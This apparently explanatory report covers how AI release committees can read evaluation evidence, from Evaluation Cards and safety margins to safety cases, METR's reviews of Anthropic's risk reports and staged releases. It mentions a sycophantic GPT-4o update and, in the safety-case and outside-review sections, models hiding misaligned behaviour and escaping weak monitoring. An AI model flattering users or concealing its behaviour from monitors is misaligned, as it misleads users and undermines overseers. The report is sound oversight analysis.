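Most new formats for AI evaluations specify what a report should contain. *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, also collects public results on a website. At that time, the site covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests) and about 102,000 results. For each result, it shows whether the report gives enough detail to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of the result can be compared.

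The site's default summary view is for regulators and other non-technical readers, and uses sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A research view lists the missing settings and the differences between test set-ups. Readers can also trace a broad score to a particular benchmark, a part of it such as the algebra questions, and the scoring rule.

This would help a decision-maker notice serious problems. Three organisations had reported scores for GPT-5 on the same mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Someone who saw only one report would not know that the others disagreed. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Across the whole collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

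The format is weaker at showing how much scores could vary by chance. Its fields for standard error and confidence interval are optional. The site warns readers when scores from different sources differ by more than 5 percentage points, regardless of the test's size. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has an 80% chance of passing each one on any run. If two teams each run it once with identical settings, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. With 10,000 such tasks, a 3-point gap would almost certainly not be due to chance, but the site would not flag it. The paper acknowledges that the warning ignores sampling variance.

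Readers of the cards must also judge for themselves what risk is acceptable and whether a score is good enough for a safety threshold. A high completeness rating means only that the documentation is full, and the paper warns that developers might present it as proof of a good evaluation. Because the cards rely on published results, they can't replace a company's internal report on confidential weapons tests.

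Evidence that the format helps comes from 12 interviews. The interviewers asked people to explore the site, rate from 1 to 10 how well it met their needs, and say what was unclear. Responses were generally positive, and one policy specialist said "it's huge" how much time the site saves. The team recruited participants through its own contacts and still plans a systematic usability study.

Saving time helps someone with hundreds of pages to read, but people's liking a format doesn't show that they will decide better with it. In the first bus study, participants found density curves more attractive than 20 dots, although they estimated probabilities less precisely from the curves. Nobody appears to have measured whether Evaluation Cards, or related formats such as Audit Cards, change a release decision.

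## Which decision procedures reduce misreading?

Even with a clear report, a committee can wait until it has seen the result to decide what counts as acceptable, or repeat only the tests that went badly. Some procedures prevent this by fixing part of the decision in advance, and others bring in another reader or give the committee help. Most of the evidence for these procedures comes from medicine, government and engineering, not from release committees.

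### Thresholds with a margin

In standard risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning and later compares the results with them (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The order matters because staff can usually judge a model in several defensible ways. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If staff choose the deciding test beforehand, the model has a 10% chance of passing it. If they choose after seeing all five results, there is a 41% chance that they will have at least one pass to choose from.

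Medical trials provide some evidence that advance commitment helps. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because ordinary treatment also improved over those years, which made a new drug's benefit harder to show.

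The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, asks companies to define levels of risk and to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but it should suit the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. Examples include abilities that improve after the assessment, testers who fail to draw out what a model can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and users who get around safeguards.

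A margin can greatly increase the number of runs. Suppose a company will accept a failure rate of up to 10% and releases a model only if the upper end of the 95% interval is below a test limit T. If the model's true rate is p, an 80% chance of passing takes about

n = [(1.96√(T(1 − T)) + 0.84√(p(1 − p))) / (T − p)]²

independent runs. With no margin, T is 10%. The other rows show larger margins.

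| Test limit T | Runs needed if the true rate is 6% | Runs needed if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no margin) | 390 | 110 |
| 8% | 1,340 | 180 |
| 7% | 4,900 | 260 |
| 6% | No number is enough | 410 |

A margin of two points adds little to the size of the test needed for a model well below the limit, but more than triples it for a model with a 6% failure rate. Two points also gives little protection if the test differs from real use. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour in ChatGPT were mostly within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Allowing for a factor of two would mean setting the test limit at 5%, which the model with a 6% failure rate should never pass.

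The upper end of the interval already allows for sampling noise, so the margin should cover other sources of uncertainty. Staff who don't write down which sources the interval and the margin each cover may count the same one twice, or assume that the interval covers poor elicitation when it doesn't.

Critics object that fixed thresholds encourage people to treat results as either pass or fail, and adding a margin only moves the cutoff. A company can reduce this effect by assigning a different action to each range of results, such as release, release with extra safeguards, more tests or refusal, and by requiring every summary to state how far the result is from the limit. The objection is a weaker argument for having no threshold, because people without one may choose a standard that fits the result. The blogger Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a flexible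 demand for a "strong argument", in a policy that the company can change at any time, leaves outsiders relying on trust. With a numerical threshold, outsiders can at least check whether the company kept to it.

Thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists new thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the same month that its rules were outdated. Revising a threshold makes sense when a test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. But if the people revising it already know the next model's scores, the new threshold is not set in advance. A company could reduce this problem by judging that model against both the old and new thresholds.

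### Written predictions

Before results arrive, each committee member could privately write down an expected failure rate, a range, and the result that would change their vote. After reading the report, they would each write a new estimate before the committee compares answers. This procedure is meant to counter the tendency to give good news more weight than bad. It also lets the committee see when two people disagree because they started from different expectations.

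Suppose an executive expects a failure rate of 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test gives 7%, with a standard error of 2 points. A Bayesian would give the result a weight of 0.5 and move to 4.5%. If the executive's new estimate is 2.5%, the implied weight is only 0.1. There may be a good reason for the low weight, such as a fault in the test, but nobody would know to ask about it without the first estimate.

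Predictions also create a record of how well a forecaster judges uncertainty. If someone gives 20 ranges that should each have an 80% chance of containing the result, about 16 should contain it. If only nine do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 1,000 times. One release can involve 20 tests, so building this record need not take years, although misses on related tests are not independent.

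There is less evidence that writing predictions down improves how people read the results. The workshop studies of policymakers used such predictions only to measure bias. The practice could even backfire if someone who has written 2% feels bound to defend it, which is a reason to keep the first answers anonymous. People could also predict a terrible result on purpose so that a merely bad one looks like good news. Scoring the predictions for accuracy would discourage this.

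### When to run more tests

A rule written beforehand can stop staff from repeating only the tests that went badly. It states which results call for more runs, how many to make, and when to stop. The example below uses a limit of 10% and assumes the runs are independent.

| Runs so far | Failures | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 or fewer | Pass |
| 200 | 10 to 24 | Make 400 more runs |
| 200 | 25 or more | Fail |
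| 600 | 45 or fewer | Pass |
| 600 | 46 or more | Fail |

A model with a true failure rate of 10% has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing, even with a second look. A model with a 3% rate passes after the first 200 runs about 92% of the time. One with a 6% rate usually needs all 600 runs, but eventually passes about 95% of the time. Staff therefore use the extra runs mainly on models whose first result was unclear. Because the second look gives a model another chance to pass, the first cut-off has to be stricter than a plain 95% interval, which would let a model pass with 11 failures in 200.

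The rule fails if staff count the old model's runs toward a retrained model's results, or if they retrain a model on the test tasks and then test it on those tasks again. The rule also doesn't address problems that no test covers, such as the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has adopted for unclear evidence during training and testing. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the same August announcement, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment. The article doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether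 OpenAI had decided in advance when to stop gathering it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its writers start with an overall claim, divide it into smaller claims, and attach evidence and assumptions to each. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report has this form. It contains eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, followed by a list of limitations.

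Readers still have to judge how the steps combine. Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four arguments that each make it only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose the odds start out even and each argument makes misalignment three times less likely. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. If all four depend on the assumption that the model isn't hiding its behaviour, together they may provide little more evidence than one argument, which would leave the probability near 25%.

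OpenAI moved towards safety cases in September 2026, when it wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only that stage of training, not deployment. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

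OpenAI also proposed that several senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review each case and that each have a veto. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that the managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If three reviewers each miss half of all flawed cases independently, about one flawed case in eight gets past all of them, but as many as half could if the reviewers share a blind spot. Vetoes also block sound cases. If each of the three independently rejects 10% of sound cases, together they will block 27%.

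The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways in which it is unsafe. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had treated the case as paperwork. To counter this, a company could ask a separate team to write the strongest case against release, though the team would need enough time and access to do it properly.

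A committee could also approve a sound case without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues raise this concern in an August 2026 study, which proposes making a decision-maker's understanding something others can assess. They are concerned about pressure to decide quickly and about AI-written documents that look coherent even if nobody involved understands them.

In one method, the decision-maker writes a short argument that they understand enough to make the decision. It covers their understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why they framed the decision that way. They also list what they don't understand and whether it matters, and they treat any unease as a reason to look for a flaw. OpenAI could have used that last step when its testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off.

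The researchers tried the method on their fictional robotics company, which wants an AI coding agent to write its product code, and on the book-length argument that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They report that in the robotics example, the analysis changed the decision, the system and the safety argument. But they were applying their own method, and the method's tests remain untried. An executive could also learn to answer such tests fluently without reading the evidence any better.

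### Outside review

An outside reviewer can catch errors that everyone inside a company shares, and doesn't have the same stake in a launch date. The reviewer reads the company's report, asks for missing evidence and publishes a separate judgement. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 survey, it found an error that Anthropic was expected to correct, so outside reviewers can at least improve the published account.

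METR published a more critical review on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

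The different reasons matter for the next release. In an invented example, two reviewers each multiply three probabilities and get a risk of 0.1%.

| | Trusts training and safeguards | Trusts limited ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model is misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| Safeguards fail | 10% | 50% |
| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If the next model is capable enough that both reviewers put the middle figure at 50%, the first reviewer's estimate stays at 0.1%, while the second's rises to 5%. A committee that recorded only that both reviewers had said "low" would have no warning of this.

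Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report. A reviewer working only from a company's report can find gaps in its argument but may not discover evidence it omits. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. The review appeared three months after the date it assessed, too late to inform decisions about the models available then.

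METR had better access for its second review, in November, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the redactions still limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up in Anthropic's research.

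Money and access can also compromise a reviewer. METR takes no payment for its work but accepts free use of companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit "embedded evaluators", who would work inside the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The embedding arrangement is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see and publish.

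### Training, discussion and decision aids

The most relevant experiments on helping people use evidence took place in government. Vivalt and Coville cite three studies of training, discussion and decision aids, and report that all three approaches had some success.

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) randomly assigned senior officials in Pakistan to training in econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to separate cause from coincidence. The training made officials more willing to pay for evidence from randomised trials and more responsive to it when they chose policies. This shows that busy, senior people can learn to use evidence better, but not that they would learn to distinguish precise results from imprecise ones, the skill a release committee most needs. Practice on simulated reports, with feedback after each answer, would train that skill directly.

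Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) found that staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department interpreted a table of figures less accurately when it concerned the minimum wage than when the same figures concerned a skin cream, because their political views biased them. In a further experiment, discussion appeared to reduce some of the biases. Discussion helps most when people bring different information or make different mistakes. It can do harm when a senior person speaks first, which is another reason for members to write their predictions privately.

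Toma and Bell (2023) asked US federal officials to value public programmes. The officials' valuations varied too little with how much good the programmes did. They became more sensitive to these differences when officials saw two programmes side by side, or used a calculator that converted each programme's effects into a common measure. A release committee could similarly see a new model beside its predecessor, with both results converted into expected failures per million uses.

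Staff could also build a calculator that gives the chance that a model's failure rate exceeds the limit. With a uniform prior and a limit of 10%, 8 failures in 100 independent runs would give a chance of about 31%. But if all 8 failures came from two of 20 tasks, a rough correction for clustering raises the chance to about 50%. A committee that trusted the calculator could not tell if someone had left out the correction.

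Small changes to the report may help too. In a follow-up experiment by Vivalt and Coville, people could respond more strongly to new results when they saw the range covering the middle half of the probability along with the usual interval, and adding that range takes almost no effort.

### Release in stages

A company can release a model in stages, starting with its own staff, then moving to selected customers and then to a small share of the public, with a review before each step. OpenAI relies more on alignment and less on isolation as a model moves through these stages.

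Anthropic restricted its Mythos-class models in this way. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had the models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, a limited set of partners used them for cyberdefence. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead, and that many companies secured their systems in the meantime. If they did, the delay made the eventual release less dangerous and also gave Anthropic time to learn. This is the company's own account, and nobody can observe what an immediate release would have done.

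Releasing a model in stages can change a decision from no to yes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being harmful. Releasing a good model to everyone gains 5 points and releasing a harmful one loses 100, so an immediate full release loses 5.5 points on average (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100). Suppose the company instead gives the model to 1% of users first. A harmful model does 1 point of damage there, and staff catch it 90% of the time before full release. This plan gains about 3.4 points on average. The committee doesn't need to be any surer about the test results to approve it, because a harmful model would do less damage on average.

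The first stage also provides far more data than most tests. If 1% of users use the model 10,000 times in a day with no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.03%. That assumes staff notice every failure, and if they notice only one in ten, the limit is about 0.3%. Early users may also differ from later ones. Selected partners are less likely than the general public to include criminals, so months of good behaviour among partners are weak evidence about misuse by the public. OpenAI gave the sycophantic GPT-4o update to a small group first, but it measured whether those users liked the update.

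Before a staged rollout begins, a company should write down which failures it will look for and which result will make it stop. Otherwise, each week without an observed failure may make the next stage seem safer than the evidence warrants, as successful flights did at NASA. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as customers start to depend on it.

Staging works only if the early harm is small and the company can reverse course. Suppose that in the example above, a harmful model has a 50% chance of doing the full 100 points of damage during the first stage, because one user with dangerous instructions is enough to cause it. The average result falls to a loss of about 1 point, so the company should withhold the model. A single breach is enough to steal a model's weights, and internal use can also carry irreversible risks, which Anthropic considers separately from reversible ones in its August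 report. For such harms, the committee has to decide before the first stage, using tests and arguments alone.
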